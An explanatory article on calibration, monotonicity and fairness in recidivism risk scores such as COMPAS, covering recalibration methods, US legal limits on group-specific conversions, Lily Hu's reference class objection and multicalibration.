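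If the method can merge any values, finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Merging distant values could also reverse the order of people whose scores lie between them. Okati and colleagues therefore merge only runs of neighbouring scores. A ten-point scale then has 512 possible solutions, including the one that merges nothing.

A standard method for a single population is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Whenever the rate falls from one score to the next, the algorithm merges the two scores and recalculates, and it stops when no falls remain. Okati and colleagues found that this can merge too much when there are several groups. One version of their counterexample has three scores, with the same number of people from each group at each score:

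| Score | Rate in group A | Rate in group B | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Group A's reoffending rate falls between scores 1 and 2, so the algorithm merges them. The merged score has a rate of 0.3 in group A and 0.4 in group B. But group B's rate at score 3 is only 0.2, so the algorithm merges again, and everyone ends up with the same score. Merging scores 2 and 3 instead would have left two separate scores, with the rate rising from 0.4 to 0.5 in group A and from 0.2 to 0.4 in group B.

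The algorithm fails because it always repairs a fall by merging the two scores on either side of it, when the better repair may involve the next score up. Okati and colleagues avoid this with dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. The method works upwards from the lowest score:

1. For each run of neighbouring scores, treat the run as the last block in a partial solution that covers every score up to that point.
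2. Look up the stored solutions that end just below the run, and keep those whose last block has a rate no higher than the run's rate in every group.
3. Choose the one with the most blocks, add the run to it and store the result.
4. After reaching the top score, take the stored solution with the most blocks.

It is enough to compare each block with the one before it, because if the rate never falls from one block to the next, it never falls anywhere on the scale. The computation grows with the number of groups times the cube of the number of scores, so it is trivial for a scale like COMPAS's. An agency can also allow small falls, up to a tolerance set for each group, to preserve more of the original scores.

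Merging values does not always leave a usable score. In the two-score example where the pooled reoffending rate rises with the score, the only fix is to give everyone the same score. Okati and colleagues suggest that if very few distinct values remain after merging, the decision-maker may need to reconsider whether to use the model at all.

They tested the method on US Census survey data covering about 3.2 million people. The outcome was whether a person had a job, an imperfect stand-in for being qualified, so the results are not direct evidence about recidivism. They trained a logistic regression model on 100,000 people and used another 50,000 to group its outputs into a set number of scores and estimate the outcome rates. In separate runs, they defined the groups by citizenship status, race, gender or disability.

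With 15 scores, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens were at risk of within-group unfairness, meaning that some higher score had a lower employment rate in their group. The risk was almost zero for people born in the US. A majority group largely determines the pooled rates, so scores that are in the right order for the whole population will usually be in the right order for the majority too. A small group's rates can follow a different order without changing the pooled rates much.

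Finer scores put more people at risk. With ten scores or fewer, under 5% of all people were at risk, but with 40 scores the figure exceeded 12% for every way of defining the groups. Okati and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy may bring more within-group unfairness, because finer scores tend to be more accurate. Some of the increase may be noise, however. If 50,000 people are spread evenly over 40 scores, a group that makes up 5% of the sample has only about 60 people at each score, and rates based on so few people will sometimes fall by chance. This noise could also exaggerate the difference between minority and majority groups.

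The dynamic-programming method always kept more distinct scores than pool-adjacent-violators, and its shortlists were only slightly longer than those from the original model. But the same repaired score often still corresponded to quite different employment rates in different groups, so within-group monotonicity did not ensure group calibration.

### Why a good AUC does not guarantee monotonicity

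AUC also depends on the order of scores, but a high AUC does not prove that risk rises with the score. Monotonicity must hold at every step, and AUC averages over all pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, so it can be high even if the reoffending rate falls between two scores. The next table shows 500 people at each of four scores.

| Reoffending rates at scores 1 to 4 | Monotonic calibration | AUC |
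|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | No | 0.70 |
| 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55 | Yes | 0.54 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 | No | 0.50 |

The score in the second row has an AUC of 0.70, about the same as the PSA's raw score in Kentucky, although people with the top score reoffend less often than those one step below. In the third row, reoffending rates rise with every step in the score, but the score barely separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders. Strict monotonic calibration guarantees only an AUC above 0.5. The relabelled score in the last row has group calibration but ranks people no better than chance.

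In *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) prove that the reoffending rate never falls as the score rises if and only if the ROC curve is concave, which means that its slope never increases from left to right. The ROC curve plots the share of reoffenders classed as high risk against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it.

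This is because lowering the threshold past a score s adds a segment to the curve. The segment's slope is the share of reoffenders with score s divided by the share of non-reoffenders with that score, which equals the odds of reoffending at s divided by the odds in the whole population. The slopes therefore decrease from left to right only if the reoffending rate decreases as the threshold moves down the scale. The area under the curve doesn't determine whether the reoffending rate rises with the score, because curves with different shapes can have the same area. Gneiting and Vogel add that curves drawn from real samples are usually not concave, and that the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm can make them concave.

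Pooled AUC can also hide a reversal within groups. In the two-score example where the pooled reoffending rate rises with the score, the AUC is 0.61 for the whole population but 0.48 in each group. The score does worse than chance within both groups, but it easily passes a test of balanced group AUC because the two groups' values are almost equal.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) splits the pooled AUC into comparisons within each group and comparisons between groups, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. In the example, pairs of a reoffender from group B and a non-reoffender from group A make up 44% of all pairs, and the score ranks 89% of them correctly. That accuracy lifts the pooled AUC above 0.5, but it reflects the groups' different base rates more than any ability to sort people within a group.

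Kallus and Zhou also trained their own model on the COMPAS data to predict violent reoffending. Its AUC was 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants, but it rated a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black reoffender 81% of the time, and a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white reoffender only 60% of the time. A score can have such a gap and still satisfy both group calibration and monotonicity. In the original four-score example, which satisfies both, the corresponding figures are 89% for a non-reoffender from group A against a reoffender from group B, and 50% with the groups reversed.

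Predictive values can mislead in much the same way as AUC. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) proves that within-group monotonicity ensures that each group's positive predictive value never falls as the threshold rises, but that the reverse is false. In the paper's counterexample, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome rate at score s is (s − 1/3)² + 1/3. The rate falls from 44% at a score of 0 to 33% at one third, then rises to 78% at 1.

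The positive predictive value at threshold t is (4 + 3t²)/9, which rises throughout, from 44% to 78%. The average above each threshold includes the high scorers, whose higher reoffending rates hide the fall in the rate at the bottom of the scale. A study that reports only predictive values at successive thresholds could therefore miss a stretch of the scale where higher scores mean lower risk. Detecting such a stretch requires the reoffending rate at each score, both for the whole population and for each group.

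## Well-calibration: scores that are probabilities

A score is well-calibrated if it equals the reoffending rate of the people who have it. Among people with a score of 0.3, for example, exactly 30% reoffend. In symbols, for every score s that anyone has,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Group well-calibration requires this inside every group separately. For every group g, and every score s that members of g have,

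P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

Well-calibration requires the reoffending rate among people with a given score to equal the score itself, unlike group calibration and monotonic calibration. A COMPAS score of 7 cannot be well-calibrated, because a rate cannot exceed 1.

A well-calibrated score is a probability of the recorded outcome, however the agency defines Y. It describes the people who share a score as a group, so among 100 people with a score of 0.3, some may be far more likely to reoffend than others.

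### Which properties entail which

The next table shows whether a score with one property must also have the others. The counterexamples are the examples from the earlier sections:

- "Scores 1 to 4" is the original four-score example, with reoffending rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in both groups.
- "Relabelled" is the same example with its scores shuffled, so that the rates run 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6.
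- "Pooled rise" is the two-score example in which the pooled rate rises from 0.34 to 0.56 while the rate in each group falls. "Pooled fall" is its mirror image.

| If a score has | Group calibration? | Monotonic calibration? | Within-group monotonicity? | Well-calibration? | Group well-calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group calibration** | – | No: relabelled | No: relabelled | No: scores 1 to 4 | No: scores 1 to 4 |
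| **Monotonic calibration** | No: pooled rise | – | No: pooled rise | No: scores 1 to 4 | No: scores 1 to 4 |
| **Within-group monotonicity** | No: pooled fall | No: pooled fall | – | No: scores 1 to 4 | No: scores 1 to 4 |
| **Well-calibration** | No: pooled rise, renamed | Yes: the pooled rate equals s, so it rises with s | No: pooled rise, renamed | – | No: pooled rise, renamed |
| **Group well-calibration** | Yes: the rate is s in every group | Yes: the pooled rate is also s, so it rises with s | Yes: each group's rate is s, so it rises with s | Yes: an average of rates that all equal s is s | – |

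In the pooled-rise example, "renamed" means that scores of 1 and 2 become 0.34 and 0.56, their pooled reoffending rates. The new score is well-calibrated, but members of group B with a score of 0.34 reoffend at a rate of 0.70.

Well-calibration and group calibration together imply group well-calibration. Group calibration makes every group's recidivism rate at a score s equal to the pooled rate at s, and well-calibration makes that pooled rate equal to s.

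### Turning a score into a probability

Wang and colleagues tested their models for monotonic calibration rather than well-calibration because, as they wrote in a footnote, one can transform any monotonically calibrated score into a well-calibrated one. But one can also do this with any score that is not monotonically calibrated.

Let h(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s), the reoffending rate at score s in the whole population. Give everyone with score s the new score h(s), and call the new score T. The people with T = t are those whose old score s has h(s) = t. Their reoffending rate is a weighted average of the rates at those old scores:

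P(Y = 1 | T = t) = Σ P(S = s | T = t) × h(s), summed over the scores s for which h(s) = t.

Every h(s) in the sum equals t, and the weights add up to 1, so the sum is t. The new score is therefore well-calibrated. This proof doesn't assume that the old rates rise with the old score.

The relabelled scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. These are accurate probabilities, but people who had a 3, the second-highest score, now have the lowest. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a more extreme case in which the score is 1 minus each person's true risk, and h turns it into the true risk.

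Monotonic calibration adds only that h preserves the ranking. If the reoffending rate strictly rises with the score, so does h, and people stay in the same order. A threshold of 3 on the original four-score scale becomes a threshold of 0.6 and selects the same people. If adjacent scores have the same rate, h merges them. If the rate falls anywhere as the score rises, h reorders people.

An agency has to estimate h from past cases, and the estimate may not fit future ones. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) note in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that this recalibration method assumes past and future cases come from the same distribution. Suppose that reoffending later falls by a quarter at every score in every group. People with a score of 0.4 will then reoffend at a rate of 0.3, so the score is no longer well-calibrated. It keeps any group calibration or monotonic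 calibration it had, because reducing every rate by the same proportion leaves equal rates equal and preserves their order.

### One conversion for everyone, or one for each group

Applying a single conversion h to everyone's score does not remove differences between groups. If h gives different scores different values, the people with the new score h(s) are exactly those who had the old score s, so each group's recidivism rate among them is unchanged. The new score can therefore have group well-calibration only if the old score had group calibration, meaning that these rates already matched across groups. If it did, a single conversion is enough to achieve group well-calibration.

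There is an exception when h merges scores. Suppose group A's rates at two scores are 0.3 and 0.5, group B's are 0.5 and 0.3, and each combination of group and score has the same number of people. The pooled rate is 0.4 at both scores, so h merges them, and the merged score has a rate of 0.4 in both groups. Monotonic calibration rules this out because it ensures that h never merges scores.

Converting scores separately for each group always works. A member of group g with score s gets the new score P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g), and the proof above applies within each group. But separate conversions can change the order of people from different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* found that in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often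 as men with a 5, so separate conversions would rank a woman with a 7 below a man with a 6. The paper adds that dividing a continuous risk estimate into deciles can produce a mismatch of at most one point, so rounding does not explain the two-point gap.

In the COMPAS case, separate conversions help the group whose risk the score overstated. Separate conversions can also widen the gap in how a court treats two groups. In the pooled-rise example, a single conversion gives scores of 0.34 and 0.56, and a threshold of 0.5 classes 100 people from group A and 900 from group B as high risk. Separate conversions give more accurate probabilities, which are 0.30 or 0.20 for members of group A and 0.70 or 0.60 for members of group B. The same threshold then classes all 1,000 members of group B as high risk and nobody from group A.

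### Legal limits on separate conversions

Separate conversions require the court or agency to know each person's group and to act on it. Two defendants with identical records would get different numbers because of their race or sex. American courts assess such distinctions at three levels of strictness, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, set out as follows:

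| Characteristic | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict | The policy is the least restrictive means to a compelling interest |
| Sex | Intermediate | The policy is substantially related to an important interest |
| Age | Rational basis | The policy has a rational connection to a legitimate interest |

Nguyen and colleagues say that this hierarchy does not bind the designers of recidivism scores, but find a consensus that race should not be an input. A separate conversion table for each race would use race just as directly, so it would very likely face the same objection.

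The law has also changed. In 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cited some affirmative action programmes in college admissions as a lawful use of race. The 2023 version notes that the Supreme Court has since barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. That ruling does not concern risk scores, but it removes the closest precedent for a conversion that uses race to make a decision fairer.

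The law on sex is less settled. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved COMPAS's use of gender because including gender made the score more accurate, but did not rule on whether this violated equal protection. New Jersey law bars pretrial release recommendations from discriminating by race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status. Illinois has a similar rule for its statewide tool. Yet Nguyen and colleagues read the New Jersey statute as a ban on using gender as an input and the Illinois statute as a rule about outcomes for groups.

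Whether a separate conversion for women is lawful depends on which of these readings applies. A ban on using gender as an input would forbid it, but under a rule about outcomes, leaving it out could itself be discriminatory, since a gender-neutral score like the one in Broward County overstates women's risk.

Measuring a racial gap in a score's accuracy is easier to defend than adjusting the score by race. California law calls for information on the predictive accuracy of pretrial tools by race and gender. An agency that finds a racial gap could look for a missing predictor that explains it, and add that predictor to improve the score without using race as an input.

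### Isotonic regression

If hardly anyone shares a score, nobody can estimate h(s) by counting reoffenders at each score. Histogram binning instead divides the scale into fixed intervals and gives everyone in an interval its observed reoffending rate. Isotonic regression derives the intervals from the data. It finds the conversion that minimizes the total squared difference between the new scores and the outcomes (1 for people who reoffended, 0 for those who didn't), provided that the new score never falls as the old one rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this conversion. It starts with each person as a separate block whose value is their outcome, then merges neighbouring blocks wherever the value falls as the score rises. Each merged block's value is the share of its members who reoffended. A new person gets the value of the block their score falls in.

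Suppose eight people, ordered from lowest score to highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second person reoffended and the third did not, so they merge into a block with a value of 1/2. The fourth did not reoffend either and joins them, which lowers the value to 1/3. The fifth and sixth merge at 1/2. The new scores are 0 for one person, 1/3 for three, 1/2 for two, and 1 for two.

Each value is the share of reoffenders in its block, so the new score is perfectly well-calibrated on these eight people. Berta and colleagues prove that this always holds for the data used to fit the conversion, but it is not guaranteed to hold for anyone else. For example, a ninth person with a very low score would get a probability of 0, which eight cases are too few to justify. In their experiments, Berta and colleagues avoid such extremes by adding a few imaginary cases to each block.

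Isotonic regression produces new scores that never fall as the old ones rise, but *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) points out that it does not assume the true reoffending rates follow this pattern. The relabelled scores have rates of 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. The method merges the middle two and gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which are correct probabilities for the merged sets of people. The unrestricted conversion, h, would preserve more information by keeping all four rates separate, but with limited data it can fit noise rather than real changes in the rate. Berta and colleagues compared the two approaches on a standard machine-learning data set. Unrestricted binning did worse on new cases as the number of bins grew, whereas isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where it did best.

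The choice of recalibration method can matter more than the improvement in calibration. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined seven image-recognition models that earlier researchers had recalibrated. On images from 100 categories, one form of histogram binning cut the average calibration error by more than 90%, but the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression kept that share at 77.0%. A smoothed version, which replaces the flat steps with sloping lines, kept it at 77.3% and reduced the calibration error slightly. The earlier study had ranked that form of histogram binning best because it measured only calibration error.

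### Why recalibration does not separate reoffenders better

Recalibration improves the numbers attached to people, but an order-preserving conversion cannot make a score better at telling reoffenders from others. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this using the likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders classed as high risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders classed as high risk. For any strictly increasing conversion f, a person's old score is at or above t exactly when the new score is at or above f(t). The same people are classed as high risk at either threshold, so both shares and their ratio stay the same.

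Isotonic regression is a partial exception, because it can merge scores. According to Pollanen, the ratio can change only at thresholds that cut through a merged block. Berta and colleagues show that, on the fitting data, the new ROC curve is the old one with every dent filled in by a straight line, so the AUC stays the same or rises. In the eight-person example, the AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.84, and for the relabelled scores it rises from 0.50 to 0.575.

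These gains come from giving the same score to people whom the old score had ranked in the wrong order. A score with monotonic calibration has no such errors, so its AUC stays the same. The unrestricted conversion can also reorder people, and it raises the AUC of the relabelled scores to 0.75.

This limit matters most for rare crimes. Pollanen found that in Broward County, COMPAS classed 39.6% of violent reoffenders and 9.2% of other defendants as high risk for violence, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The odds that a person classed as high risk will reoffend equal this ratio times the odds in the whole population. If 3% of defendants commit a violent offence before trial, a typical figure, only about 12% of those classed as high risk would do so. For that share to reach 50%, the ratio would have to be 32. Recalibration could replace the label "high risk" with an accurate probability of 12%, but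 raising that probability would require better information about defendants.

### Calibrated scores that are uninformative or manipulated

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be almost useless. Berta and colleagues observe that if it rains every other day in some city, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated.

A risk score can do the same for each group. In the four-score example, 40% of group A and 60% of group B reoffend. A score that assigns 0.4 to everyone in group A and 0.6 to everyone in group B matches these rates, so it has group well-calibration and every other property in the table above. But it cannot distinguish between members of the same group, and a threshold of 0.5 would detain everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

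A subtler change can target particular people. In the well-calibrated version of the four-score example, the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Someone could give a score of 0.4 to all 100 members of group B who have a 0.2, and to 100 members chosen at random from those who have a 0.6. Of these 200 people, 80 reoffend (20 who had a 0.2 and 60 who had a 0.6), which is 40%.

| Score | Group A: people (reoffenders) | Group B before | Group B after |
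|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 (80) | 100 (20) | nobody |
| 0.4 | 300 (120) | 200 (80) | 400 (160) |
| 0.6 | 200 (120) | 300 (180) | 200 (120) |
| 0.8 | 100 (80) | 400 (320) | 400 (320) |

Group well-calibration still holds. But a court that detains everyone with a score of 0.3 or more now detains the 100 lowest-risk members of group B, while it releases 400 members of group A with the same 20% risk. An agency could produce this result by ignoring whatever information distinguished the two sets of 100 people. Comparing AUCs would barely reveal it, because both groups started at 0.725 and group B's AUC falls only to 0.700. Wang and colleagues regarded a gap of about that size in Kentucky as small.

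Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel make the general argument in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, using the example of a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without using race. The bank scores people only by zip code. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, the score satisfies group calibration. If most Black applicants live in zip codes with high default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have qualified them for a loan. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

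The bank loses profit by turning away good customers, which Corbett-Davies and Goel take as a mark of discrimination. The equivalent harm in the court example is that the court detains 100 people who would be released under its own standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a designer who leaves out an important predictor through inexperience can cause the same harm. An auditor cannot tell from calibration what the designer's motive was, or even that anything is missing. The auditor has to ask what other information was available and whether using it would separate people further by risk.

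Broad labels create another opportunity for manipulation. Suppose an agency sorts people into low, medium and high risk, using lower cut-offs for one group than for the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that, when the groups' risk distributions differ, the agency can choose the cut-offs so that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The labels then satisfy group calibration, but a court that detains everyone labelled high risk will detain some members of one group and release equally risky members of the other. An auditor cannot detect this from the labels and outcomes alone, and needs the underlying scores or the cut-offs.

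## Why decision-makers expect these properties

Wang and colleagues tested for group calibration and monotonic calibration partly because, they wrote, people who use risk scores expect both. They cited Chouldechova's paper, which is about statistics, not how judges read scores. Whether judges read scores as having both properties is an empirical question, but writers on the subject also give three main arguments about whether judges should be able to.

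### The same meaning for everyone

The same-meaning argument supports group calibration:

1. A judge uses a risk score as evidence of how likely a defendant is to reoffend.
2. If the score has group calibration, people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.
3. A judge who knows the score therefore learns nothing more about the risk from the defendant's race.
4. The judge can therefore read the score in the same way for everyone, without asking about race.

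The argument doesn't require the score to be a probability, because a judge can treat two people with a score of 6 alike without knowing the reoffending rate at that score. But step 3 assumes that the judge knows only the score and the defendant's race, and judges usually know much more.

### A reason to take race into account

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, defend calibration by considering what a judge would do without it:

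1. A judge wants the best available estimate of each defendant's risk.
2. If a score lacks group calibration, people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their race.
3. The judge can therefore improve the estimate by considering race, and has a reason to do so.
4. A score should not give judges that reason.

In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a 5. A judge who knows this and wants to be accurate will treat a woman's 7 like a man's 5. Few people would object to that, but many would object to a judge who adjusted scores by race.

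The argument requires the judge to know which group's risk the score overstates. A judge who only suspects a problem may instead stop trusting the score, and Pleiss and colleagues warn of that too. The strength of the reason to consider race also depends on how much the groups' outcome rates differ at the same score. A gap of one percentage point would give a judge little reason, while a gap of twenty would give a strong one. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures this gap at each score and combines the gaps into one figure, giving more weight to scores where both groups are well represented.

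Group calibration removes the reason a judge seeking accurate predictions would have to consider race, but Pleiss and colleagues concede that users' own biases may still lead them to treat the same estimate differently for different groups. And if an agency achieves group calibration by converting scores separately for each race, it uses race to calculate the score so that the judge doesn't need to use race to interpret it.

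### Stricter treatment for higher scores

The argument for monotonic calibration is shorter:

1. Courts treat people with higher scores more strictly, for example by detaining them.
2. Only a higher risk can justify the stricter treatment.
3. The reoffending rate must therefore rise with the score.

The second premise suits bail better than sentencing, because American law in principle punishes people for past crimes. The conclusion also does not specify whether the rate must rise in the whole population or within each group.

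Prison staff similarly expect that a worse record won't lower a person's score and that progress in rehabilitation won't raise it. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built models that can never violate this expectation, as possible replacements for RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalan prisons since 2009. Their constraint governs how a person's features affect the score, whereas monotonic calibration is about how the score relates to reoffending. A model could therefore satisfy the constraint and still produce a score at which people reoffend less often than those one step below.

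### Ranking people, comparing groups and weighing costs

The property an official needs depends on the decision.

| Decision | What the official must know | Property required |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 50 supervision places to the people most likely to reoffend | Who is riskier than whom | Monotonic calibration |
| Treat people from different groups alike if they have the same score | Whether their reoffending rates match | Group calibration |
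| Detain a person only if release would do more harm | The chance of reoffending | Well-calibration |

A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs a probability, because the decision weighs the risk of a new offence against the harm of detention. Let D be the harm of detaining someone, R the harm of a new offence that detention would prevent, and p the chance of that offence. Detention reduces the expected harm if p × R > D, or p > D/R. A judge who thinks a new offence would be four times as bad as the detention should detain people whose risk is above 25%. The judge cannot compare a COMPAS score of 7 with 25% until someone converts the score into a probability. For the comparison to be right for every group, the converted score must satisfy group well-calibration.

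Practitioners describe this as the difference between relative and absolute risk. A relative score, such as a COMPAS decile, ranks a person against others, while an absolute score estimates the chance of an event. Mistaking one for the other can make a person look much safer or much more dangerous than they are.

### Lily Hu's objection

The philosopher Lily Hu disputes the same-meaning argument in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. She objects that a person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated across some of them and not others. In her example, everyone has a score of 8. The table shows the share of each kind of person that reoffends, and each cell represents the same number of people.

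| | Men with an 8 | Women with an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Black, aged 35** | 80% | 80% |
| **Black, aged 20** | 100% | 60% |
| **White, aged 35** | 100% | 60% |
| **White, aged 20** | 90% | 70% |

The rate is 80% for both Black and white people at every age, but it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Her chance of reoffending seems to be 80% if she is grouped with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if she is grouped with women, and 70% if she is grouped with 20-year-old white women. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. It goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach, and Hu says it has no agreed solution.

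A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right reference class for her. The same-meaning argument works for everyone only if the score is calibrated within the right class for each defendant. If race alone were enough, no other fact about a person, such as old age or a disability, should change a judge's estimate, which Hu finds very hard to believe. An agency cannot solve this problem by calibrating the score in every possible group, because only a perfect predictor would be calibrated in all of them. If a predictor makes any errors, one can define a group that consists only of the people it got wrong.

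People who say that scores mean the same thing "on average" accept that a group's rate is not each member's own risk, but they still assume that race is the right way to group people. Hu thinks writers overlook this assumption because the people in their examples have only one feature, such as being Black or white, so there is only one way to group them.

Hu argues that a general method for identifying each person's right reference class would not save the same-meaning argument either, because a judge could then look up the rate for that class directly and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score. The argument works only if a judge knows that the calibrated groups include the right classes but cannot identify the right class for each defendant.

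Hu's table also weakens Pleiss and colleagues' argument. Among 35-year-old women with a score of 8, 80% of Black women and 60% of white women reoffend. A judge who knows a defendant's age and sex therefore has a reason to ask about race, even though the score is group-calibrated by race. Group calibration removes that reason only for a judge who knows nothing but the score.

### Replies to Hu

Hu considers the reply that calibration concerns groups, not individuals. On this view, women's scores taken together mean the same as men's, and nobody claims to know what Emily's own score means. Hu answers that an algorithm scores people, so there is no "woman score" for calibration to compare. The reply also loses what made the same-meaning argument attractive, which was its guidance on how to read a particular defendant's score. Emily gains little from the fact that the average woman with her score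 has the same risk as the average man with it.

Another reply, which Hu finds in the work of the philosopher Brian Hedden, is that miscalibration treats people unfairly because of their group membership. Hu says this again assumes that the group is the right reference class. She also asks in what sense a judge who looks only at a score treats Emily as a white person, and not as a woman or a 20-year-old. Sometimes a model fails someone because of their group, for instance if the group was too small for the model to learn its patterns. But showing this requires facts about the model and the society that a comparison of rates cannot provide.

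*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of people and one can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of interest. This is sensible advice for an agency that is buying a tool, but someone still has to decide which sets are of interest. There may be good legal and historical reasons to check calibration by race, but they would not determine whether Emily's chance of reoffending is 80% or 70%.

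Hu's conclusion is compatible with such checks. She allows that calibration may help to uncover other kinds of unfairness. She disputes the claim that calibration is better than other group criteria because it determines what an individual's score means.

### Calibration across many overlapping groups

If calibration by race is not enough, an agency could require calibration for many groups at once. This requirement is called multicalibration, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) credits to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). For every chosen group and every score s, the reoffending rate among members with that score must be close to s. The groups may overlap, so Emily can count as white, as a woman and as a 20-year-old.

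Converting scores separately for each group does not achieve this, because correcting the score for one characteristic can make it wrong for another. Suppose an agency converts the 8s in Hu's table to 0.8. This is correct for each race and each age, but 12.5 percentage points too high for women and 12.5 too low for men. So the agency gives women 0.675 and men 0.925. But among people with 0.675, 70% of Black people and 65% of white people reoffend, so the score is now 2.5 points too low for Black people and 2.5 too high for white people.

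A multicalibration algorithm handles this by repeating the corrections. It looks for a group and a score where the reoffending rate differs from the score by more than a tolerance, moves those people's scores to match the rate, and searches again. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores, so the process must end. With a tolerance of three percentage points, it would stop after the correction for sex, because the scores are then within 2.5 points of the reoffending rates for both races, both ages and both sexes. Yet Black women of 35 have a score of 0.675 and a reoffending rate of 80%. The agency would find this error only if it had included that combination in its list of groups.

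Longer lists of groups and smaller error tolerances require more data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, the number of cases needed for a finite collection of groups grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups and with 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. Adding groups therefore requires relatively few extra cases, but halving the error takes about eight times as many. The paper also proves that measuring an existing score's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than building a multicalibrated score, so outside auditors may have difficulty checking one.

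A simpler correction than multicalibration needs less data but guarantees less. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, divided COMPAS scores by ten to treat them as probabilities and used 1,000 Broward County cases to adjust them. A regression found one adjustment for each of five groups (Black, white, Hispanic, male and female), and each person's score changed by the sum of the adjustments for their race and sex. The average adjusted score then roughly matched the reoffending rate in each group. But scores can be right on average for women and still be too high for low-scoring women and too low for high-scoring ones. Multicalibration rules that out because it requires scores to match the reoffending rate at each score level within a group.

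Hu finds multicalibration unconvincing as a reply. She accepts that it may make predictions more accurate, but says it gives scores a fixed meaning only to the extent that it solves the reference class problem. As long as the predictor makes errors, some groups will remain miscalibrated.

That last point depends on which groups one allows. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) covers groups defined by the predictor's inputs. The best possible predictor from those inputs gives each combination of features its true outcome rate, so it is calibrated in all such groups. In Hu's table, a score with a separate value for each of the eight cells would be calibrated in every group defined by race, age and sex, although it would not identify which 70% of the women like Emily will reoffend. In Hu's argument, the group in which every imperfect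 predictor is miscalibrated consists of the people it got wrong, and nobody can identify those people when the court decides.

Multicalibration therefore answers part of the objection. It can make a score reliable for every group on a long list, and a judge who knows only the features that define those groups then has little reason to adjust the score. But the agency chooses which features to record. If it began to record employment, each cell of Hu's table would split in two, and Emily's 70% might become 60% or 80%.

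### Equally accurate models that disagree

The choice of model raises a similar difficulty. A model that uses only race and age would give Emily a score of 0.8, and one that uses only sex would give her 0.675. Both are well-calibrated in Hu's example, but a court that detained everyone with a score of at least 0.75 would jail her only if it used the first model.

Singh and Castillo measured how often real models disagree in this way. They used records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, and counted a person as a reoffender if they committed a new crime within five years and returned to prison for it. They produced 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, but quite different weights on the same features.

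When Singh and Castillo tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, two models gave a person the same label 91% of the time on average. All 78 models gave the same label to nearly 70% of the people. For the other 30% or so, roughly 560 people, the label depended on which model the prison service adopted. The average for pairs is higher because when one model labels a person differently from the other 77, the label is no longer unanimous, but 97% of the pairs still match.

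Most of the disputed cases were close to the threshold between the two labels, which makes the arbitrariness less alarming than it could have been. Equally accurate models can in theory disagree much more, and earlier studies often found more disagreement on other data, including COMPAS data. But models that agree can still be wrong, and Singh and Castillo found that the models' errors largely overlapped. The comparison also covered only labels, and two models might both label someone high risk while giving quite different risk estimates.

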